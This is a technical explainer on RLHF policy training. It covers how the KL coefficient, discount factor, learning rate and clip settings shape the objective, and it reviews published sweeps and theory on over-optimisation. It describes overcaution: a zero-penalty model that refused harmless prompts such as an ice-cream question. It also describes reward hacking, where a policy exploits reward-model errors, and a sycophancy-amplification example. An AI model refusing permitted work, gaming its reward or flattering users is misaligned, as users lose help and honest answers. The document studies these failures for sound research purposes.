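# Hyperparameter Sensitivity in RLHF Policy Training: KL Penalty, Discount Factor, Learning Rate and Exploration

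## How RLHF trains a policy and where the settings enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits aims that nobody can write down as a rule, such as clarity, tact or helpfulness. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Before this last stage, engineers choose a few numbers by hand, called hyperparameters, which include how firmly to hold the model near its starting point and how large each update may be.

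Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the pipeline into three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a pretrained language model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating example responses. Annotators then compare responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred response higher. Finally, a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm samples new responses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model. The recipe took its standard form in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). By Lambert's count, that paper used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the RL step. The reward model is usually a modified copy of the SFT model. *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes removing the last layer, which would produce token probabilities, and training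 the rest to output a single number.

The KL coefficient, the discount factor, the learning rate and the exploration settings all belong to the RL stage, which usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each training step, PPO samples responses, scores them, subtracts a penalty token by token, estimates how much better each token was than expected, and updates the model.

### The objective and the reward for each token

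*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in RL terms. The language model is the policy (π). The state is the prompt plus whatever the policy has written so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token fully determines the next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. An episode ends when the policy produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

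For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, training tries to maximise

$$
J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)
$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, θ is the policy's parameters, and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two are identical. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy trained to maximise its scores without a constraint can score highly while producing poor text. In theory, the best policy under this objective is the reference model with each response's probability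 multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then renormalised.

PPO needs a reward for each token, whereas the objective is about whole responses. The two fit together because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It follows, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) sets out, that the divergence over a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives the construction that most implementations follow:

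$$
r_t = -\beta\left(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right) + \mathbf{1}_{t=T}\,r(x,y)
$$

Classic PPO applies β in the reward, subtracting β times the log-probability ratio at every token. The last token, *T*, also receives the reward model's score. A fine-grained reward model would instead give a score at the end of each segment.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a detailed study of a summarisation set-up, the code reads the reward model's score only at the end-of-sequence token, because the model's outputs at other positions are meaningless. A response cut off at the length limit has no such token. Lambert's remedy is to give these responses a fixed penalty instead of a score, because scores for truncated text are unpredictable. The length limit and the size of the penalty therefore also affect the reward, though few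 discussions of tuning list them alongside β.

### Returns, the critic and the advantage

A token near the start of a response earns almost nothing directly, yet it shapes everything after it. The return credits it with what follows:

$$
G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k}
$$

The discount factor γ shrinks a reward for each token of delay. In RLHF it is usually 1, so delay does not shrink the reward. Lambert's reason is that the reward model scores the response as a whole, so the algorithm should treat all the tokens in a response as one action.

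Returns are noisy, because one sampled response is a small sample of what might have followed. PPO therefore trains a critic, a second network that predicts the return from a partly written response. Its prediction at state *s* is *V*(*s*), and it covers the reward after deduction of the KL penalty. The advantage of a token is the amount by which the outcome beat the prediction, and PPO estimates it with generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

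$$
\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\quad\text{where}\quad \delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)
$$

Each δ is a one-step prediction error, equal to the reward just received plus the critic's new prediction, minus its old one. *V* is zero after the last token because there is nothing left to predict. λ sets how many later errors count. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) writes out the two extremes. At λ = 0, only the next error counts and the estimate relies entirely on the critic. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is *G*_t − *V*(*s*_t), the observed return minus the prediction. *CLaaS* (2026), a study of continual training that also sets λ and γ to 1, describes this as assigning the final reward to all tokens.

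### A five-token example

Suppose the policy writes five tokens, the reward model scores the response 1, and β is 0.05. The tokens' log-probability ratios are 0.2, −0.1, 0.5, 0 and 0.4. These ratios and the critic's predictions below are invented for illustration.

| Token | Log-probability ratio | Reward r_t (β = 0.05) | Return (γ = 1) | Critic's prediction | Advantage (γ = λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
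| 1 | 0.2 | −0.010 | 0.950 | 0.50 | 0.450 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.005 | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.955 | 0.60 | 0.355 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.980 | 0.80 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1 − 0.020 = 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.90 | 0.080 |

The third token incurs the largest penalty because the policy makes it about 1.65 times as likely as the reference model does. The second token adds a small bonus because the policy is less likely than the reference model to write it. A single token's penalty can be negative in this way even though the KL divergence, an average over everything the policy might write, never is. The log ratios sum to 1.0, so the return from the first token is 1 − 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.95, which is the value the objective assigns to this sample. With β at 0.001, the return would be 0.999, and the penalty would have almost no effect.

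### The policy update

The policy should now make tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely. PPO usually takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses, so after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. It corrects for the mismatch with the ratio

$$
\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}
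$$

and minimises the clipped loss

$$
L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)
$$

The clip ratio ε limits how much changing a single token's probability can improve the loss. With ε = 0.2, a token with positive advantage that had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it contributes a gradient until its probability reaches 0.12, and none beyond that. If the token's advantage is negative, its gradient becomes zero once its probability falls below 0.08. The clip never blocks a move back towards the old probability.

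Two older models appear in these formulas, and *Back to Basics* (2024) distinguishes them. π_old is the policy that generated the current batch, so it changes with every batch. π_ref stays fixed in the standard set-up. The clip ratio therefore limits how fast the policy changes, while β limits how far it moves from π_ref in total. In the InstructGPT paper, γ is the weight on a pretraining loss, not a discount factor.

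If the algorithm takes only one gradient step per batch, ρ equals 1 and ε has no effect. Lambert notes that many language-model runs work this way, which leaves the KL penalty as the main restraint. His examples of runs with more steps come from RL with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct, replaces the reward model. DAPO, a training method for reasoning models, takes 16 steps per batch, and the Tülu 3 recipe takes 4 for its models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. A published clip ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps per batch.

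The learning rate, which appears in none of the formulas above, scales the parameter change that the optimiser computes from the gradient of the loss. PPO has two learning rates, one for the policy (often called the actor) and one for the critic, which learns separately by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the returns. A badly chosen learning rate for the critic harms the policy indirectly by making the advantages inaccurate.

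Exploration settings are the first to take effect, when the policy samples its responses. A higher sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more frequent, and the number of samples per prompt sets how many alternative responses are available for training. Some implementations also add an entropy bonus to the loss, which favours spreading probability over more tokens.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the critic. It draws a group of *G* responses to the same prompt, scores each, and gives response *i* the advantage

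$$
\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}
$$

Every token of the response receives this same number, so the last column of the example table would no longer vary from token to token. In this form of GRPO, γ and λ have no role, and samples per prompt becomes a central setting because the group supplies the baseline. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no learning signal for that prompt. The clipped loss is the same as in PPO. The KL penalty moves from the reward to the loss, as a separate term equal to β times the divergence. The algorithm's name does not determine this placement, since *VeriGate* (2026) also writes its PPO objective with a separate KL term. The placement matters when comparing β values across papers, because a penalty in the reward passes through the critic and GAE before it reaches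 the policy, while a penalty in the loss acts directly.

### One run's settings

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of an ordinary PPO configuration in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They trained five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and scored the responses with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Each run took about 420 update steps at a batch size of 256, with responses capped at 256 tokens. The table lists their settings beside the typical ranges in a practitioner's handbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which are rules of thumb rather than measurements.

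| Setting | Where it enters | Glass and colleagues | Handbook range |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | Reward for each token, or the loss | 0.001, fixed | 0.01–0.2 |
| Discount factor γ | Return and GAE | 1.0 | 0.99–1.0 |
| GAE λ | Advantage estimate | 1.0 | 0.9–0.99 |
| Clip ratio ε | Policy loss | 0.2 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Actor learning rate | Policy's parameter update | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
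| Critic learning rate | Critic's parameter update | 10⁻⁵ | not given |
| Temperature | Drawing responses | not given | 0.6–1.0 |
| Samples per prompt | Drawing responses; GRPO's baseline | not given | 4–64 (GRPO and similar) |

The KL coefficient β is a tenth of the lowest value in the handbook's range, but the penalty was not necessarily weak. Reward models have no common scale, and multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the trade-off between reward and KL as dividing β by ten, so β doesn't show how strong the penalty is unless the spread of the scores is also reported. The λ of 1.0 is also above the handbook's range, and above the 0.95 that Lambert calls a common default. The critic's learning rate is ten times the policy's, whereas in *CLaaS* the two are equal. The paper's hyperparameter table omits the temperature, the number of samples per prompt and the number of gradient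 steps per batch, so anyone repeating the run would have to use the training library's defaults or guess.

### Three meanings of sensitivity

Researchers who call RLHF sensitive to its hyperparameters may mean that changing a setting alters the score, makes training collapse, or changes which of two methods ranks higher, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

To measure how sensitive a score is to a setting, one varies that setting, holds the others fixed and plots the score. The result depends on which score is plotted and what range of values is tested. The proxy reward is the reward model's output, which the policy is trained to increase, while a gold reward is a more trusted measure used to check whether quality also improved. Lowering the KL coefficient β can raise the proxy reward while reducing the gold reward. Lowering the discount factor γ from 1 to 0.99 leaves only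 about 8 per cent of the final reward at the first token of a 256-token response, even though the change looks small next to a tenfold change in β.

Training collapses when a setting passes a threshold. A run can improve steadily at one learning rate but fall into repetitive text or lose its reward altogether at a slightly higher one. Averaging over runs hides this, so the share of runs that fail at each value is more useful. Safe values may also change with model size. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 developers cut the number of PPO update passes per batch from 4 to 1 to keep training stable for their 405-billion-parameter model, a need that a sweep on the small models would not have shown.

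Readers of a paper that proposes a new algorithm care most about how it ranks against others. Tran and colleagues, working with verifiable rewards, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with PPO and with GRPO. PPO scored 87.4 per cent and GRPO 87.6 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, and they scored 72.0 and 76.1 per cent respectively on MedQA, a set of medical questions. A slightly better learning rate for PPO could plausibly reverse the MATH result, while the MedQA result would take a much larger improvement to reverse. Their GRPO baseline also drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clip bound, so its scores reflect those settings as well as the algorithm. A change in settings can move both methods' scores a lot without changing their ranking if the scores move together, but even a small change in scores can reverse the ranking if the gap was small.

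## What the KL coefficient does and which values work

The best policy under the training objective is the reference model reweighted by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward and β is the KL coefficient. Deriving this formula and plugging in numbers shows why changing β sometimes has a large effect and sometimes has none.

### The optimal policy

Take one prompt *x* and suppose that the policy can give the possible responses any probabilities that sum to 1. Since *r* = β log exp(*r*/β), the reward and the penalty fit into a single sum:

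$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}
$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values need not sum to 1. Dividing by their total, *Z*(*x*), makes it one:

$$
\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)
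$$

The objective equals −β KL(π‖π*) + β log *Z*(*x*). The term β log *Z*(*x*) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a tilt of the reference policy towards high-reward responses. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues interpret it in *SuperHF* (2023) as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the evidence. On either reading, a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. If β is zero, there is no KL penalty, and the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

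Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.9 and response B 0.1, and the reward model scores A 0 and B 1. The odds of B against A are 1 to 9 under the reference model, and the optimal policy multiplies them by exp(1/β).

| β | exp(1/β) | Optimal share of B | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 10.9% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23.2% | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 28.0 | 75.7% | 1.21 |
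| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

Almost all the change in the policy's divergence from the reference model happens between β = 1 and β = 0.1. Above that range, the policy barely leaves the reference model. Below it, the divergence is already close to its maximum, which here is log 10, or 2.303 nats. A sweep entirely above or entirely below this range would therefore show little effect from β.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability ratio for two responses by exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β). Only the difference in reward matters, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the optimum. A reward difference of β multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.72.

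A real run may stop well short of π* because it takes a limited number of steps and one set of parameters must work for every prompt.

### Why β means little without the reward's scale

Multiply every score by a constant *c*. The objective becomes

$$
c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = c\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)
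$$

The factor outside the brackets does not affect which policy is best, so scaling the reward by *c* is equivalent to dividing β by *c*. The effect of β therefore depends on its size relative to the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt. If the two responses above had scores of 0 and 10, β = 1 would already give B a share of 99.96 per cent.

Papers seldom report that spread, but Mukobi and colleagues report something close to it. Their reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 1.43 on responses from LLaMA-7B, a base language model, and 2.35 on responses from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of it. These figures pool many prompts, however, so they include irrelevant differences between prompts as well as the differences between answers that affect the trade-off.

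Many training programs also normalise rewards, and the effect of β then depends on whether they do so before or after subtracting the KL penalty. If the code divides the reward model's score by its standard deviation *s* and then subtracts the penalty, the effective coefficient in the original reward units is *s*β, which drifts as *s* changes during training. If the code subtracts the penalty first and then divides the result, the balance between reward and penalty stays the same. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group of responses but does not rescale the KL term in the loss, so its effective penalty is weakest on prompts where the scores nearly agree.

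Shifting the rewards should matter much less than rescaling them. Mukobi and colleagues found that with PPO, whitening the rewards, which rescales them to a standard spread, improved performance, while centring them on zero made no noticeable difference.

Response length also affects the balance between the score and the KL penalty, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. A policy that drifts by 0.01 nats per token accumulates 0.64 nats over 64 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000. At the same β, the longer response incurs about sixteen times the penalty, but its score is not scaled up to match.

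### Too high and too low

A β that is too high limits how much reward the policy gains. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers raised β to 2.0, 100 times their default, on a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, and the reward on validation prompts fell significantly. They were testing whether a strong penalty would restore scores that RLHF had lowered on DROP and SQuAD, two reading-comprehension benchmarks. Even at 2.0, with the pretrained model as the reference, the penalty did not fully restore them. Mixing pretraining data into the updates worked better, so a high β is a poor way to preserve a particular ability.

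A β that is too low lets the policy exploit errors in the reward model. Mukobi and colleagues give an example from their method, SuperHF, which replaces PPO with supervised training on the best-scoring of several samples. When asked how ice cream machines dispense ice cream, a model trained with a KL coefficient of zero said that the conversation broke community standards and could not continue. It gave nearly the same reply to almost every prompt from a set designed to provoke harmful answers. Refusals presumably scored well on those prompts, and the model came to refuse harmless ones too.

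They also measured how similar a model's answers to different prompts were. The run without a penalty reached the highest reward, but its responses became nearly identical. With a coefficient of 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower and the responses stayed about as varied as the base model's. SuperHF measures divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, so its coefficients are not comparable with PPO's.

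The damage can be less obvious than this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the optimal-policy formula to ask when training makes an unwanted trait, such as telling users what they want to hear, more common. Suppose a fraction *p* of the reference model's responses has the trait. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(*r*/β) among those responses and *m*₀ the average among the rest. The trait's share then changes by

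$$
\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}
$$

The paper multiplies the reward by β, so a small β there means weak optimisation. If the reference model almost never shows a trait, there is little to amplify, because *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero. The direction of change depends on which group has the higher average reward when the penalty is strong, but the best-scoring responses dominate the averages when it is weak.

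Lowering β can therefore change whether training makes a behaviour more or less common. In a hypothetical example, 20 per cent of the reference policy's responses are sycophantic. A tenth of those score 3 and the rest score −1, while every honest response scores 0. Sycophantic responses score worse on average (−0.6), and at β = 10 the optimal policy reduces their share to 19.2 per cent. At β = 1 their share rises to 36.9 per cent, and at β = 0.3 to 99.8 per cent. A trial at a strong penalty would not reveal this increase.

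### Over-optimisation and the KL penalty

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested how far a policy can safely move from its starting point. The experiments used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Smaller proxy reward models were trained on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses, and policies were optimised against these proxies. As the policies moved further from their starting point, the gold reward first rose and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

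With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under PPO followed

$$
R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)
$$

where *a* and *b* are fitted constants that have nothing to do with the KL coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). The same value of *a* fitted every size of proxy model, so differences in *b* alone determined how far a policy could move before quality declined. The size of the policy made little difference: policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

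Most of these runs had no KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues varied it in one experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so a penalised run looks better on the training curve than it is. Runs with different coefficients followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and a stronger penalty made the gold reward settle at an earlier point on that curve. Gao and colleagues liken the effect to early stopping. A plausible reason for the higher proxy reward is that the penalty discourages changes that don't increase it, so more of the policy's remaining movement goes into changes that do.

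If this holds generally, β and the number of training steps are partly interchangeable, and a "best" β applies only to runs of a given length. A team that can measure quality reliably could omit the penalty and stop training when quality peaks. Without such a measure, the penalty still helps because the policy settles instead of continuing to drift from its starting point. The experiment is narrow, though. It mostly used PPO's default settings, and the paper warns that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the growth of divergence, and the paper could not explain why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

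*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the formula to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well as the formula. So it is better established that the gold score rises and then falls than exactly what shape the curve takes.

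How much divergence a reward model can support also depends on its training data. Gao and colleagues saw less over-optimisation with more comparisons but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the reference policy is at most

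$$
\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}
$$

*K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons, and *p* the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to the prompt. Quadrupling *K* doubles the possible gain until *K* reaches log(1 + 2*pM*). Raising *K* further cannot help because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit. The limit is 7.6 nats when *pM* is 1,000 and 14.5 nats when *pM* is a million, so a thousand times as much data roughly doubles the limit.

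Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. They optimised by picking the best of several samples or by tilting the policy directly, and did not use PPO. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same improvement, so the budget in nats does not carry over to PPO. A reward model trained on few comparisons probably still needs a tighter limit under PPO, and a β tuned for one reward model may be wrong for its successor.

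### When reward errors have heavy tails

Limiting the divergence does not necessarily limit the harm, although all of the above assumes that it does. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of a response and *X* is the reward model's error, and they ask how often extreme values occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does in a power law. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

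If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. It does this by moving a small amount of probability onto extremely high scores. Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a reward above *t* is *t*⁻³. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ adds at least as much, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the tail is instead light, such as *e*⁻ᵗ, the same two changes each produce a divergence of about 10 nats, so the KL penalty is effective against them.

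The optimal-policy formula also fails in the same circumstances. *Z* is the reference model's average of exp(*r*/β), which is infinite at every positive β when the reward is heavy-tailed, so no choice of coefficient gives an optimum.

If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, these policies earn very high proxy rewards while their true value approaches a level no higher than the reference model's. A companion theorem shows that if the error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without bound as β approaches zero.

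Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores on 30,000 random token strings were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for over 13 nats of KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out rarer and more extreme scores.

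The theorem proves that the dangerous policies exist, but training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together. Also, a model with a limited context can write only finitely many responses, so its rewards have a maximum and can be heavy-tailed only within that range. Capping the reward removes the problem but may distort the reward when very large values are genuine, as with a trading system's profits.

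The theory also does not explain why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They point out that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra unit of proxy reward would bring Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) units of gold, so the gold reward would never fall. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails, suspect that error and true value are not independent, since responses that a reward model overrates may be bad in systematic ways. Heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models would also explain the fall. On either explanation, the KL term in the objective cannot by itself explain why RLHF works in practice.

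The later experiments of Aouad and colleagues offer some indirect reassurance that extreme errors did not dominate, because the policies gained gold reward much as a light-tailed model predicts. But the researchers drew 600 responses per prompt, which provides almost no evidence about errors that occur once in a billion responses.

### The sweeps of 2022 and 2023

Two early sweeps with PPO found very different best values. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* had labellers rate the outputs of policies trained with different KL coefficients. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The penalty mattered even though the runs also mixed in pretraining data. The poor result at 0 is consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings, since a run of fixed length with no penalty may have continued past the point where output quality peaked.

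Mukobi and colleagues varied β in PPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model. They scored the policies with a second reward model, which was trained on different prompts than the one used in PPO.

| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.18 | −2.13 |

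Each mean covers 400 responses. If their spread resembles the standard deviation of 1.76 that the paper reports for an RLHF model, the sampling error is about 0.09, not counting variation between repeated runs. The jump between 0.1 and 0.2 is large by comparison, but the differences from 0.25 to 0.4 could be noise.

With β at 0.1 or below, the reward model's scores were no better than the −2.73 that LLaMA-7B obtained in a separate evaluation before any fine-tuning. In theory, a lower β should raise these scores, whatever it does to true quality. Mukobi and colleagues attribute the low scores to unstable training. Their sweep therefore measures how much penalty that particular PPO set-up needed to learn at all, rather than over-optimisation.

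The two optima differ by a factor of 10 to 20 partly because a low β caused different problems in each study. OpenAI's runs trained successfully but people disliked the results, whereas those of Mukobi and colleagues failed to train. Mukobi and colleagues also fixed every other setting at the value that worked best at β = 0.2, which favours 0.2 in the comparison. They used batches of 16 responses against OpenAI's 512, so their updates were probably much noisier, and they had no pretraining data to steady the policy. Response length may also have contributed, since OpenAI allowed up to 1,000 tokens and longer responses accumulate a larger penalty at the same β.

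A difference in reward scale is probably not the main explanation. These reward models learn scores whose differences predict the odds that a person prefers one response to another. In a calibrated model, a difference of 0.7 corresponds to a 67 per cent preference and one of 0.95 to 72 per cent. Mukobi and colleagues report an accuracy of 67 per cent, and OpenAI's cross-validation gave about 70 to 72 per cent. If both models were well calibrated, their typical score differences were similar in size, not close to ten times apart. No experiment has distinguished between the remaining explanations.

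### Sweeps since 2025

More recent sweeps mostly use other algorithms. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports one with online direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has a judge model pick the better, and trains the policy on the choice. DPO turns the optimal-policy formula round. Solving it for the reward and subtracting one response from another cancels *Z*:

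$$
r(y_1)-r(y_2)=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right)
$$

The policy's own log-probability ratios thus serve as the reward. The right-hand side must equal log 9, or about 2.2, for 90 per cent confidence that one response is better. The bracket must then reach 22 nats at β = 0.1 and about 1,100 nats at β = 0.002. A smaller β pushes the policy further, as in PPO, but this method has no external reward scale, so β values do not transfer directly between the two.

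The sweep covered β values of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002, with 40,000 training prompts. Quality under the gold judge peaked at an Elo rating of 357 with β at 0.1 and 1,122 with β at 0.002. On the conventional Elo scale, that gap means winning about 99 per cent of comparisons. The improvement was uneven across values, but weakening the penalty did not raise proxy reward at the expense of gold reward. The best value was the lowest tested, so the true optimum may be lower still. The corresponding smoothed KL values were only 0.061 and 0.887, so these policies may never have moved far enough from the reference policy to over-optimise.

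*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested three values of the KL coefficient, β, in a method that alternates between collecting preferences and updating the policy, with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses. The middle value, 0.03, gave the best results after the third round on two benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics and on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general instructions. The larger value constrained the policy too much, and the smaller one gave less stable gains. Performance improved from round to round at all three values, so the method still worked when β changed moderately. However, the researchers kept the product of β and the weight on the exploration bonus constant, so the weight rose whenever β fell. The differences in results may therefore not be due to the KL penalty alone.

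| Work | Training method | Values of β | Best | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | PPO with pretraining data | 0 to 2 | 0.01–0.02 | Human ratings |
| Mukobi and colleagues | PPO | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | Second reward model |
| *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Online preference learning with exploration bonus | Three values | 0.03 | Benchmarks |
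| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Online DPO | 0.002 to 0.1 | 0.002 | Gold judge |

The best values in the table span a factor of 100, and each comes from a different algorithm, reward and measure of quality, so they are at most starting points for a search. A logarithmic grid suits the search better than evenly spaced values because β acts through an exponential. When two values give similar quality, the KL divergence at the end of each run is also worth recording, since it shows whether the policies moved equally far. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, for example, varies the coefficient and reports reward against KL divergence for its two algorithms.

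In RL with verifiable rewards, the trend has been towards no KL penalty. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) traces the coefficient β in GRPO work from 0.04 to 0.001 and then, in several cases, to zero. Its explanation is that a rule that checks answers contains no learned model for the policy to exploit. That argument does not extend to RLHF, where the reward comes from a learned model. The same paper used a penalty in only some of its own experiments, which trained a system to answer differently worded versions of a question consistently. Where correct answers were available, the researchers also rewarded accuracy and set β to zero. For long answers without a reference, they kept β at 0.05, because a policy can also become consistent by giving the same empty answer every time.

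Their advice on choosing β applies equally to learned rewards. They recommend starting with a small value, using a language model to judge accuracy on held-out questions, and raising β if degenerate answers appear. They warn against choosing β by the training reward, which rose steadily in their set-up as β fell, so that choosing this way would always have led to no penalty. Periodically replacing the reference model also lets the policy move further from the original model, and in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) this worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start.

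## Changing the reference model, schedule or form of the KL penalty

The same β can restrain a policy to very different degrees, even with the same reward model, because β multiplies a divergence whose size depends on the reference model and on the formula used to estimate it. Some training programs also adjust β during training, so the published value may be only the initial one.

### An averaged reference model

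In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) replaced the usual SFT reference with the averaged weights of two SFT models, which were fine-tuned from the same base model on the same data with different random seeds. PPO still started from one of the two models, but the penalty measured divergence from the average. They tried this with Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, and for each method used the β that gave the highest win rate.

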